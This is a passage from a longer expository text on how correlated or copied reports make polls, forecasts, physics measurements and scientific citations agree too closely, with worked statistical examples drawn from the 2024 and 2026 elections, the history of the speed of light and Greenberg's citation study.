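Suppose two candidates are tied and a pollster interviews 800 randomly chosen voters. The margin (one candidate's share minus the other's) has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 3.5 percentage points. About 52% of such polls will show a margin within 2.5 points of a tie, and about 16% will show one candidate leading by more than five.

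These figures assume perfect samples. Real pollsters also differ in whom they reach and how they word their questions, which should spread their results further, and a race that isn't tied should produce fewer near-ties. So if many more than half the polls land within 2.5 points of a tie, something other than random sampling has made them agree.

### The 2024 dispute

Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, applied this test just before the 2024 US presidential election. His database held 249 October polls from the seven swing states. As quoted in emptywheel's *Male Pollsters Shocked — Shocked!! — When a Woman Pollster Discovers Women Voters*, he reported that 193 of them, or 78%, put Kamala Harris and Donald Trump within 2.5 points of each other. Given the sample sizes, he expected about 55%. Hot Air (2024) quoted his estimate that independent polls had a 1 in 9.5 trillion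 chance of bunching this tightly. In Wisconsin, according to *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024), 92% of the polls were within 2.5 points, for which Silver gave odds of 1 in 2.8 million.

*A lot of state poll results show ties* (NBC10 Boston, 2024) describes a similar pattern that Josh Clinton and John Lapinski found in a larger set of 321 swing-state polls. They compared the polls with the results expected from random samples of 863 people, the polls' average sample size, if every state were tied.

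| Margin in the poll | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tie, after rounding | 11% | 21% |
| 1 point or less | 32% | 39% |
| More than 5 points | 10% | 3% |

Clinton and Lapinski offered two explanations for the close agreement. A pollster who gets an odd result might choose weights that bring it closer to other polls, for fear of looking foolish. They thought it more likely that pollsters were independently weighting their samples in similar ways, by party or past vote, and that this reduced the differences between polls.

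### What weighting does to the spread

Silver's odds assume that a poll varies as much as a simple random sample. But pollsters give some people's answers more weight than others', so that the sample matches what they believe about the electorate. Wang (2024), in *Herding, or judgment?*, argued that this weighting can look like herding. He simulated an electorate in which 45% lean Democratic, 45% lean Republican and 10% are independent. The Democrat wins 90% of the first group, 10% of the second and half of the third.

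The effect is easy to calculate if the groups stand for how people voted last time. An unweighted poll varies partly because it happens to reach too many past Democrats or too many past Republicans. Weighting each group back to its known size removes this source of variation and leaves only the variation within groups. If each voter counts as +1 or −1, the variance is $1-0.8^2 = 0.36$ within either party's group and 1 among independents. For a poll of 800 people, then,

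$$\text{unweighted: } \sqrt{\frac{1}{800}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{weighted: } \sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.36 + 0.1\times 1}{800}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

No pollster in this example has looked at anyone else's result. The same weighting would raise the share of polls expected to land within 2.5 points of a tie from Silver's 55% to about 75%. At least 193 of 249 polls would then land that close about one time in four, so the odds of 1 in 9.5 trillion are almost no evidence of copying. The example doesn't rule out copying, though, because it assumes that all the pollsters weighted this way, that every state was tied and that the firms' methods added no differences of their own.

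Copying could have produced the same bunching. If each pollster moved its result a third of the way towards the average of the earlier polls, the spread would fall from 3.5 points to about 2.4. By the formula for shading derived earlier, the true standard error would then be about 1.7 times the naive one. Weighting, by contrast, removes real sampling noise, so if the weights are right, the average of many polls is as precise as their spread suggests.

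### When the weights are wrong

Weighting doesn't correct pollsters' shared error if the assumption they have in common is wrong, and it can even create one. Suppose 100 voters, in the proportions of Wang's example, are evenly split this time, but two past Republicans who have switched to the Democrats now tell pollsters that they didn't vote last time. Pollsters find 43 past Republicans instead of 45 and 12 non-voters instead of 10, so they weight the first group up and the second down. But the 43 are more loyal than the original 45, because they don't include those two switchers. The weighted poll therefore shows the Republican ahead by about two points in a tied race.

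Every pollster who uses this method will make the same error, and a larger sample won't reduce it. With 50 such polls and a spread of 2.3 points, the naive standard error of the average is 0.33 points, about a sixth of the error they share.

Nuttycombe and Foley argue in *Total Recall Bias* that after the 2024 election, a disproportionate number of Trump voters, many of them unhappy with his record, stopped saying they had voted for him. Polls weighted to the 2024 result would then give too much weight to loyal Trump voters. They estimate that this makes national polls for the House of Representatives understate the Democrats' margin by one or two points.

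### The search for herding in 2024

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) examined the 2024 polls. Its report, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), confirmed that the swing-state polls were unusually close together but found no evidence that herding was the reason.

| Final two weeks | Standard deviation of swing-state presidential polls | Average error, all contests | Average overstatement of Democrats, all contests |
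|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.5 points | 5.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 2020 | 3.3 points | 5.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 2024 | 2.3 points | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |

Across these three elections, the polls were most accurate in the year they agreed most closely. In 2020 their spread looked normal, although they shared a large error. But the narrow spread in 2024 still understated the risk of error. If fifty polls with a standard deviation of 2.3 points were independent, their average would have a standard error of about a third of a point, yet polls that year overstated the Democrats by almost three points.

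A pollster can copy only results that have already appeared, so a copied result should lie closer to earlier polls than to later ones. In the task force's first test, Pasek and colleagues measured each poll's distance from the average of other firms' polls in the seven days before its release, and from their average in the seven days after. In 2024 the two distances were statistically indistinguishable overall, and only one firm's results were significantly closer to the earlier polls. Allowing for each firm's usual lean didn't change this.

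The test is weak in a race that hardly changes, because the polls before and after a release have nearly the same average. Suppose a firm moves its result a third of the way towards the average of ten independent polls. Its published margin will typically be about 2.5 points from the average of those ten and 2.6 points from the average of the next ten. A few dozen polls are too few to detect a difference that small.

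The second test is more convincing. The task force obtained the raw answers from 59 samples from polling firms and weighted them all by the same mechanical method, using demographics and, where possible, 2020 vote. The rows below use slightly different sets of samples.

| Weights | Standard deviation of the errors | Average overstatement of Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 points | 9.9 points |
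| Each firm's own | 4.8 points | 4.3 points |
| The task force's, by demographics and 2020 vote | 4.1 points | 3.4 points |

The published results were slightly further apart than mechanical weighting would have made them. If the firms had nudged their figures towards the consensus, the results should have been closer together. The main doubt is about who took part, since a firm that had altered its results would have had good reason to withhold its data.

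In the same table, the common weights removed almost half the spread and about two-thirds of the average error, but the reweighted samples still shared an error, overstating the Democrats by more than three points. Pasek and colleagues warned that similar methods can amplify shared blind spots. One blind spot in 2024 was people who had not voted in 2020. They leaned Republican, and pollsters underestimated how many of them would turn out.

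Polls that agreed on the overall result often disagreed about particular groups of voters. Some showed Harris winning Hispanic voters nationally by 25 points, while others showed her behind. We would expect this from weighting on past vote, which makes the total more stable but not necessarily the result for each group. It also fits herding, because a pollster who wanted to match the consensus would care most about the headline figure.

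### Bunched again in 2026

On October 31, 2026, the Washington Post reported that polls varied less than normally expected in 13 of the 27 races it examined, including the Senate races in Maine and Texas. The Post suggested, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Have Been Unusually Similar* (2026), that pollsters were correcting their samples in similar ways, by asking people how they had voted in 2024. Thirteen of 27 is a striking count only if the Post set a strict threshold for low variation, because chance alone would put about half of all races below the typical spread.

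This time the polls erred in the other direction. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that they correctly pointed to Democratic gains but generally understated the party's advantage. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) calculated that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. They beat their averages in 18 of 22 Senate races. If each average had been equally likely to miss in either direction, independently of the others, Democrats would have beaten at least 18 of them about once in 460 elections.

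Texas had one of the largest errors. The final average put the Democrat James Talarico 2.6 points ahead, but *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) used an early count in which he led by 12.1. Democrats also gained the seat in Maine, where *2022 Senate polls offer warning for candidates leading toss-ups* (Edwards, 2026) reported a Democratic lead of 3.3 points on the eve of the election. The large miss in Texas doesn't show that bunched polls were worse than others, which would require comparing the errors in the Post's 13 races with those in the other 14.

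The size of the error also varied by firm. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters' final surveys in six close Senate races. The New York Times and Siena missed by 2.1 points on average, and Emerson, which had polled four of the races, missed by 7.2. These firms had not all converged on one number, though every miss of more than five points understated the Democrats.

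Morris attributes most of the miss to the models pollsters use to decide who is likely to vote, especially those that relied heavily on whether people had voted before. He runs a poll that weights on past vote choice, and *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* (Morris and Nir, 2026) defends that practice. The argument depends on when the pollster applies the weights. Morris's poll matched all adults to the 2024 result, in which Trump beat Harris by 1.5 points in the two-party vote. Among those who said they would definitely vote in 2026, recalled votes favoured Harris by 5.2 points, almost the same margin as among actual voters.

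A pollster who instead forced the *likely voters* to match the 2024 result would have replaced Harris voters with Trump voters in about 3.25% of the sample. According to the post-election survey that Morris cites, Harris voters backed Democrats for the House by 97% to 2%, and Trump voters backed Republicans by 91% to 7%. Each replacement would therefore have moved the House margin about 1.8 votes toward the Republicans, and together they would have understated the Democrats' margin by almost six points. National House polls understated it by about five.

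This shows how one plausible assumption can create an error larger than the spread of the polls, though it doesn't prove that pollsters made that mistake. People who told Morris's poll they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. A large recall error in his samples is therefore unlikely, unless another error offset it.

### Britain in 2015 and Australia in 2019

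The final polls before the 2015 British general election put the Conservatives and Labour within about two points of each other, but the Conservatives won by more than six. The *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British General Election Opinion Polls* (Sturgis et al., 2016) concluded that the main cause was unrepresentative samples, with too many Labour voters and too few Conservatives. It also found that the final polls varied less than random sampling would predict, and could not rule out herding.

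The day before the vote, the pollster Survation completed a telephone poll with the Conservatives on 37% and Labour on 31%, almost exactly the eventual result. Its chief executive didn't publish the figures because they looked too far out of line. The AAPOR task force's test compares published polls, so it leaves out unpublished results like this one.

An outlying poll can be wrong. Shortly before the 2024 election, Ann Selzer published a poll that put Harris three points ahead in Iowa, against the consensus, and Trump won the state by 13. Selzer would have looked wiser if she had withheld the result, but when a pollster withholds every surprising result, the average loses independent errors that should cancel one another.

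Australian polls in 2019 were even closer together. The final polls all put Labor's share of the two-party vote between 51% and 52%. Labor got 48.5% and lost. A random sample of 1,500 people has a standard error of about 1.3 points on a party's share, more than the whole range of those polls. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, put the odds against such close agreement in 16 of the campaign's polls at more than 100,000 to 1. Like Silver, he treated the polls as independent random samples. One company produced both the Newspoll and Galaxy surveys, so there were fewer separate pollsters than there appeared to be.

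In an industry inquiry into the Australian polls, Pennay and colleagues (2020) again blamed unrepresentative samples and could not rule out herding. Voting is compulsory in Australia, so bad guesses about turnout were a much less likely cause than in the United States.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

Economists who forecast growth or company earnings don't draw random samples, so no formula predicts how much they should disagree. It is tempting to read their disagreement as a measure of how uncertain the future is. Barron, Kim, Lim and Stevens (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, showed what this leaves out. Their decomposition has the same form as the expected sample variance of correlated reports:

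$$D = V(1-\rho)$$

Here $D$ is the dispersion of the forecasts, $V$ is uncertainty (the expected squared error of one forecast), and $\rho$ is the correlation between forecasters' errors. Dispersion can therefore fall because forecasters know more, which lowers $V$, or because they share more of their errors, which raises $\rho$.

In their model, all analysts have the same public evidence, with precision $h$, and each also has private evidence with precision $s$. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error.) If they combine the two correctly,

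$$V = \frac{1}{h+s}, \qquad \rho = \frac{h}{h+s}, \qquad D = \frac{s}{(h+s)^2}$$

When analysts have no private evidence, they all repeat the public estimate, so their forecasts have zero dispersion even though uncertainty is at its highest. As private evidence improves, dispersion rises and then falls, so the same dispersion can come from a group with weaker private evidence or one with stronger private evidence. Suppose the public evidence alone would miss a company's earnings per share by 10 cents, and 20 analysts make forecasts.

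| | Private evidence a quarter as precise as public | Private evidence four times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one forecast | 8.9 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Correlation between errors | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of the forecasts | 4.0 cents | 4.0 cents |
| Typical error of the average | 8.0 cents | 2.2 cents |

An investor who saw only the forecasts could not tell these groups apart. Once the company has reported its earnings, the error of the average provides the missing information. If $SE$ is the expected squared error of the average of $N$ forecasts, then

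$$V = SE + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)D$$

In the first column, this gives 64.8 + 0.95 × 16 = 80, the square of 8.9 cents. The formula isn't reliable for a single quarter, because the average can be close to the truth by luck. Researchers therefore have to combine many quarters or companies and assume they are alike.

Some surveys avoid this problem by asking forecasters for probabilities as well as a best guess. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that inflation will be between 2% and 2.5%. The width of her distribution measures her own uncertainty, which researchers can compare with how far apart the forecasters' best guesses are.

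Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, used such answers from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and showed that uncertainty equals disagreement plus the expected size of future shocks that affect everyone's forecast. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable guide to uncertainty when conditions are stable and the forecast is for the near future, but a poor one when large common shocks are likely. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, studied individual forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey and found little tendency for uncertainty and disagreement to move together.

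These stated distributions can be too narrow, because forecasters can be overconfident. But actual errors also show how far disagreement can understate uncertainty. In the US survey described earlier, growth forecasters' errors had correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 with one another. By the formula of Barron and colleagues, the standard deviation of their forecasts would be only 40% to 45% of a typical forecaster's error.

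### Analysts who exaggerate their differences

A forecaster may also have reasons not to report her best guess. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers can end up imitating each other to protect their reputations. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, while less able ones see only noise, so agreeing with a colleague makes a manager look able. If both turn out wrong, employers can attribute the mistake to bad luck that would have misled any able manager, an excuse that isn't available to a manager who is wrong alone.

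*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even allowing for accuracy. They also stayed closer to the consensus, which is evidence that analysts shade their forecasts to protect their jobs. But staying close to the consensus is also sensible for an analyst with little private evidence, so closeness alone doesn't show that she is shading her forecast.

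Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) devised a test for this in *Who Herds?* Suppose the consensus forecast is $1.00 a share and an analyst's evidence points to $1.10, with a typical error of 10 cents. If she reports $1.10, actual earnings are equally likely to fall above or below her forecast. If she shades it toward the consensus, to $1.05, earnings will beat it about 69% of the time. If she exaggerates her difference from the consensus and reports $1.15, earnings will fall short of her forecast about 69% of the time.

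The test therefore measures how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and how often those below it turn out too low, then averages the two rates. The average is one half for honest forecasts, lower for herding and higher for exaggeration. An unforeseen recession makes the high forecasts too high more often and the low forecasts too low less often, so averaging largely cancels its effect. Shared information doesn't distort the result either, because an honest analyst has already allowed for it.

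Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts "anti-herd", meaning that their forecasts differed from the consensus in the direction of their private evidence, but by too much. This was true of analysts on average, so inexperienced analysts could still make timid forecasts. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) offered one possible motive. If only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, being right alone is worth more than being right in a crowd, so forecasters have reason to exaggerate their differences from others.

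Exaggeration makes the individual forecasts worse but can make their average better, the reverse of what happened when Estimize users saw the consensus. If each of the 20 analysts with weak private evidence in the table above doubles her distance from the public estimate, the typical error of one forecast rises from 8.9 cents to 10, and the standard deviation of the forecasts doubles from 4 cents to 8. But the typical error of the average falls from 8.0 cents to 6.3, because the average now gives more weight to the analysts' private evidence, whose errors cancel, and less to the public evidence, whose error they share.

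## Do scientific results follow earlier results?

Physicists publish a measurement with a stated error, and better measurements later show whether that error was large enough. The history of physical constants can therefore show whether results agreed too closely with one another and whether the true value lay outside the range they supported.

### The speed of light

Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, describes how measurements of the speed of light settled on a wrong value between 1935 and 1941. The last column of this table shows how far each value was from today's figure, 299,792.458 km/s, as a multiple of its stated error.

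| Source | Speed of light (km/s) | Stated errors from today's value |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | 4.1 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | 0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | 1.8 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0.0 |
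| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 1.0 |

The first four measurements lie within 5 km/s of one another, although their stated errors range from 6 to 15 km/s. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, four results would agree this closely only about 1% of the time. Yet all four are at least 16 km/s too low, so each missed the true value by more than its stated error. We would expect results to agree this closely and still miss the true value if they shared an error.

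Anderson made two of the four measurements, so some agreement is unsurprising. But looking back in 1957, the physicist Raymond Birge counted eight results from six investigators who used four completely different methods. On average, the results agreed twice as well as their stated errors implied. Different methods should have different faults, and Birge saw no reason for all of them to err by a similar amount in the same direction.

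Birge had contributed to the agreement himself. In 1934 he suggested 299,776 ± 4 km/s, partly on the basis of preliminary data from the 1935 experiment. He also set that experiment's stated error, 6 km/s, from the spread of the readings he judged good. If he had used the spread of all the readings, 13.3 km/s, today's value would be only 1.4 errors away from the experiment's result.

Radar helped to expose the mistake. Engineers calculate distance from a radar signal's travel time, so using a speed of light that is 16 km/s too low makes every 100 km come out about 5.5 metres short. Carl Aslakson found such a discrepancy between radar distances and ground surveys, which did not depend on the accepted speed of light, and calculated the speed that would remove it. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service independently got almost the same speed.

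### Stopping when the answer looks right

Birge thought the earlier results agreed because of when investigators stopped looking for faults in their experiments. In his account, a new precision experiment usually has many faults, and its first results are far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for the faults and corrects them until the result is close to that value, then stops looking.

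Suppose the true speed is 299,792 km/s and the accepted one is 299,776. A laboratory's apparatus has one fault that raises its reading by 20 km/s and another that lowers it by 20, so its first reading is right by luck. The experimenter looks for a fault because the reading is higher than the accepted value. If she first finds and corrects the fault that raises the reading, she gets 299,772 and stops. If she first corrects the other fault, her reading rises to 299,812 and she keeps looking. She copies nobody's number and her corrections are valid, but the accepted value still affects her result because it determines when she stops looking, and therefore which fault remains.

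Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a case that fits this account. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron that their model predicted would equal 1. They got 1.02 ± 0.10, although the correct value is about 2. The physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Peter Galison suggested that Einstein and de Haas might have unintentionally corrected the faults that made their result too high and left the ones that made it too low.

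### How often are the stated errors too small?

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared past measurements of several constants with later values. According to Jeng, they found that results for almost every constant were more spread out around the correct value than the stated errors allowed. Isaac notes that the official recommended values show the same overconfidence. Their stated uncertainties shrank steadily, but new recommendations often fell outside the range given for earlier ones.

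*Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists 17 values of the electron's charge published between 1913 and 1951. Today's value falls within the stated error of only eight, whereas we would expect about 12 if the stated errors were accurate standard deviations. Six are off by more than three times their stated error, which should happen about once in 370 measurements. Some of the values come from reviews that reuse other people's measurements, so the misses are not independent. One of the worst misses is the last value, from a 1951 review, which was too low by 14 times its stated error.

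These misses show that physicists overlooked sources of error, but not that they followed one another. Laboratories that each overlook different faults will also understate their margins of error, and their results will disagree. This has happened with the gravitational constant. Physics World reports that some of the best laboratories have published sharply conflicting values for it since 2000.

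Results that agree too well are better evidence of influence. Henrion and Fischhoff found one such case in measurements of the ratio between two versions of the ohm, which should equal 1 if every calibration is correct. Given the stated errors, the measurements had only a 1 in 200 chance of clustering so tightly around 1. This is suggestive, but they looked at several constants, so at least one was more likely to look odd by chance.

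A sudden shift between two groups of results is also suspicious. Physicists measure how far certain particle decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. According to Henrion and Fischhoff, the six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but the later, more accurate ones differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations. Nothing in the experimental procedures explained the difference.

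The Particle Data Group, a collaboration that compiles and averages particle measurements, publishes graphs of how its averages have changed; recent ones include *History plots* (2024). In its 1980 edition, which Jeng quotes, the group warned of a "psychological danger" in publishing tables of right answers. It saw some truth in the old joke about the experimenter who keeps correcting errors until the result agrees with earlier experiments, and then publishes.

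Some of the graphs show long trends, but these are weak evidence of influence because each new average reuses earlier data. Even if all the measurements are independent and equally precise, the average of the first 10 and the average of the first 20 have a correlation of 0.71. New measurements that scatter around the previous result instead of the eventual average are stronger evidence. BenZvi's university lecture slides, *Physics 403*, include an example from measurements of particle masses.

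### Feynman's story about the electron

The best-known account of physicists following an earlier result is *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974), a speech to graduating students at Caltech. Robert Millikan had measured the electron's charge by watching oil drops move through air, and his value was slightly too low. Feynman said that each later value was a little higher than the last until they settled at the right one. In his telling, physicists looked hard for mistakes when their result was far above Millikan's, and less hard when it was close.

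Feynman gave no references, and the published values support only part of his story. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan reported 1.592 in 1913 and again in 1917, and today's value is 1.6022. The next measurements on the 2021 list, which used other methods, gave 1.5924 in 1928, 1.5988 in 1929 and 1.6031 in 1931. These values do rise step by step, but there are only three of them, over three years. J. A. Bearden published the 1931 value even though it exceeded Millikan's by 11 times its own stated error. Two values based on oil drops followed in 1936, at 1.585 and 1.607, so those physicists were not all staying close to Millikan or to each other.

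The list has no new measurements between 1917 and 1928, and it can't include results that physicists decided not to publish. Some physicists may have behaved as Feynman described. But the shift in the values looks more like the result of a change of method than a gradual move away from a famous number.

In its *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, the US standards agency NIST traces most of Millikan's own error to the value he used for the viscosity of air, which affects how fast a drop falls. That value came almost entirely from one of his students, who had made a subtle experimental mistake. The calculated charge varies as the viscosity to the power 3/2, so a viscosity about 0.4% too low makes the charge about 0.6% too low. When physicists reanalysed Millikan's data with the correct viscosity, the result agreed with the X-ray value.

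Anyone else who used the same wrong value for the viscosity of air would have made the same error, even without knowing Millikan's answer. Shared inputs like this produce agreement just as copying does, but they need a different remedy, because hiding earlier results from experimenters won't correct a wrong input.

*Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) puts some of the blame on Millikan's selection of data, which made his margin of error too narrow. Jeng reports that Millikan claimed to have used every drop from 60 days of work but left some out, a few of them because their charges looked wrong. Including them would have widened the margin but would not have revealed the viscosity error, which changed every drop's calculated charge by the same proportion and so hardly affected how much the charges differed from one another.

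Influence and shared error can also occur together. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) attributes changes in the measured expansion rate of the universe largely to the discovery of systematic errors, but also to peer pressure. It adds that following a field's leaders sometimes works out well, as it did with general relativity, which became standard physics because elite physicists endorsed it, before there were persuasive observations.

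### Hiding the answer

Physicists now often use *blind analysis* to avoid looking for faults only until they get the expected result. Someone adds a secret number to the data, and the analysts look for faults without knowing how close they are to the accepted value. In the example with two faults, the experimenter could no longer use the fact that 299,772 looked right as a reason to stop. She would have to decide beforehand which checks to make, or continue until she ran out of faults to look for.

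A search for free quarks shows how blind analysis can change a result. Quarks have charges of one-third or two-thirds of an electron's, and physicists have never confirmed one on its own. William Fairbank's group measured the charges on small niobium spheres and got −0.343, 0.001 and 0.328 electron charges, close to −1/3, 0 and 1/3. Calculating the charges from the raw data was complicated, and critics suspected that the group's expectations had influenced the results. The group therefore repeated the analysis with a random offset hidden from the analysts, and got 0.189 and 0.253, each with an error of 0.02. These values matched no major theory.

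The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures the magnetism of a particle similar to the electron, used two layers of blinding for its 2021 result. An outsider slightly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with a further hidden offset. They removed their own offsets only after finalising their results, and learned the clock's true rate only after comparing those results and deciding to publish. So the groups couldn't adjust their results to match earlier experiments or one another.

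Blinding turns a bias towards the accepted value into errors that are equally likely to fall above or below it. It doesn't help analysts find an error they never think to check for, such as Millikan's wrong value for the viscosity of air.

### Chains of claims in biology

Many biological papers report a claim instead of a number, for example that one protein activates another. In *Microparadigms*, Rzhetsky, Iossifov and colleagues (2006) studied a very large set of such claims about molecular interactions that software had extracted from published texts. They used a statistical model to estimate each statement's "momentum", meaning how strongly it influenced the interpretation of later experiments. They estimated momentum separately for statements on the majority and minority sides of a disagreement.

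"Microparadigms: Chains of Collective Reasoning in Publications about Molecular Interactions" reports that published statements tended to affect later interpretations whether or not the statements were true. It concludes that anyone who builds a biological model from the literature may have to treat the statements as ordered chains rather than independent observations.

The model could not establish whether most results in the chains were right. The data were consistent with fewer than 5% of results being false, and also with more than 90% being false, but anything in between was unlikely. If ten papers agree, all ten could be right, or the first could be wrong and the others could have interpreted unclear results in light of it.

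The method may also mistake a real biological difference for a disagreement. Ganguli's *Microparadigms in cell biology?* quotes Burns, a researcher who admired the work but wanted future models to include details such as the type of cell or animal. Two proteins might interact in one kind of cell but not in another, so contradictory papers could both be correct.

### How a claim gains authority

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced a single claim through the medical literature. Inclusion body myositis is a disease that weakens the muscles, and many papers said that patients' muscle fibres contain abnormal amounts of β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, or related molecules. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations between them, and identified the most authoritative papers using a method similar to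 a search engine's.

All ten of the most authoritative papers supported the claim, but only four contained relevant data from patients. All four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

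| | Four supportive papers | Six critical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 214 citations to these data | 94% | 6% |
| Citations per paper, on average | about 50 | about 2 |

The laboratory that produced the four supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones. It left one of these two out of all its later discussions of β amyloid, though it cited other data papers on the subject 104 times.

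Most of the claim's apparent support came from papers with no data on it. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper through others to an earlier one. If a new paper cites a review that cites ten supportive papers, that citation adds at least ten paths. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Of all paths, 95% ran through four reviews by one research group. A reader who followed the references would repeatedly reach the same few experiments, and people often fail to discount such repetition.

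Some claims also grew stronger as authors repeated them. One paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it to support the statement that the deposits come before other damage. Three papers said that another group had confirmed the claim, but that group had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

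Greenberg then simulated a literature in which every author who cited supportive data also cited comparable critical data available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six critical papers became authorities. So selective citation was enough to produce the imbalance, though the simulation doesn't show whether the claim is true.

Greenberg called the process an information cascade, but it differs from the cascades in the binary model, where later people's evidence stays hidden because their choices no longer reveal it. In this case, researchers had published the contrary evidence, and others overlooked or ignored it.

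Greenberg studied only one claim, so we can't tell from that study how common such extreme imbalances are. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found a much milder bias in research on a chemical used in plastics. Papers that reported harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that did not. In Greenberg's study, papers that supported the claim averaged over 20 times as many citations as papers that were critical of it.

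### What happens in a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, usually by weighting each by one divided by its squared standard error. If the studies are independent, the standard error of the combined result is one divided by the square root of the total weight. Combining the first four measurements of the speed of light this way gives 299,773 ± 5 km/s, which is about four standard errors below the true value.

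An analyst who averages several studies has some protection if they report their own standard errors. She doesn't have to estimate their accuracy from how closely they agree, so copying can't shrink her margin of error by making the results more alike. But her margin of error will still be too small if the studies' errors are correlated and she treats them as independent. For example, if ten studies each have a standard error of 10 units and the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.3, the standard error of their average is about 6.1 units. She would calculate about 3.2 units if she assumed independence.

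| Number of studies | Standard error assuming independence | True standard error | "95%" interval covers the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 28% |

Ninety more studies make the combined result only slightly more accurate, but they make the analyst far more confident.

The usual check for disagreement can't detect this problem. The analyst divides each study's distance from the combined result by that study's standard error, squares the quotients and adds them up. For $n$ independent studies with accurate standard errors, this sum, called $Q$, averages $n-1$. A correlation of $\rho$ between the errors multiplies that average by $1-\rho$, as it does the expected sample variance, so for the ten studies above it is 6.3 instead of 9. A common *random-effects* method widens the margin of error only if $Q$ exceeds $n-1$, which would happen here only about one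 time in six. The Particle Data Group multiplies the error of an average by $\sqrt{Q/(n-1)}$ when measurements disagree too much, but does not adjust it when they agree too well. For the four measurements of the speed of light, $Q$ is about 0.13 instead of the expected 3, so neither method would have widened the margin.

Selective citation can also determine which studies the analyst finds. If she had looked for evidence on β amyloid by following references from the leading reviews, she would probably have found the four supportive papers and missed most of the six critical ones. Searching a medical database systematically, as Greenberg did, would have found all ten.

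Even a complete search can return studies with the same weakness. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of the references in 51 studies of patients who had surgery to remove cancer that had spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but only twice cited an article that questioned the operation's effectiveness. If surgeons everywhere choose the patients who were likely to live longest anyway, all 51 studies will make the operation look better than it is, even though citing the same papers doesn't make different patients' survival times correlated. Combining the studies would then narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

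## How can copying be detected and the lost information recovered?

A systematic search can recover published results that other researchers ignored, but not the signals lost in a cascade. An analyst can at best estimate how much independent evidence went into the answers. The group's organiser can prevent signals from being lost by changing how people answer.

### Signs of copying

Unusually close agreement suggests that answers aren't independent, but we can recognize it only if we know how much independent answers would differ. We know this roughly for polls, but not for guesses about the number of seats in a concert hall. Exact repeats are stronger evidence. If 15 out of 100 people say that a hall has 1,937 seats, they probably didn't each guess that number, though they may have got it from a guidebook rather than from each other.

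The order of the reports can also help reveal copying, because people who copy change the estimate less and less as the sequence goes on. Suppose people estimate the number of seats in turn, and each has a private signal with a typical error of 300 seats. Each person reports the average of all the signals so far, which she can work out from the previous report and her own signal. The tenth person's signal has a weight of one tenth in her report, so her report typically lies 32 seats from the one before it. If all ten had reported independently, hers would typically lie 316 seats from the average of the other nine.

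Reports can also converge because later people know more, as analysts do when they forecast just before a company announces its earnings. Choosing the order at random rules out this explanation, provided no news arrives between reports. People may also be copying even when the spread stays steady. If everyone gives the earlier reports the same fixed weight, the gaps between reports hardly shrink after the second one.

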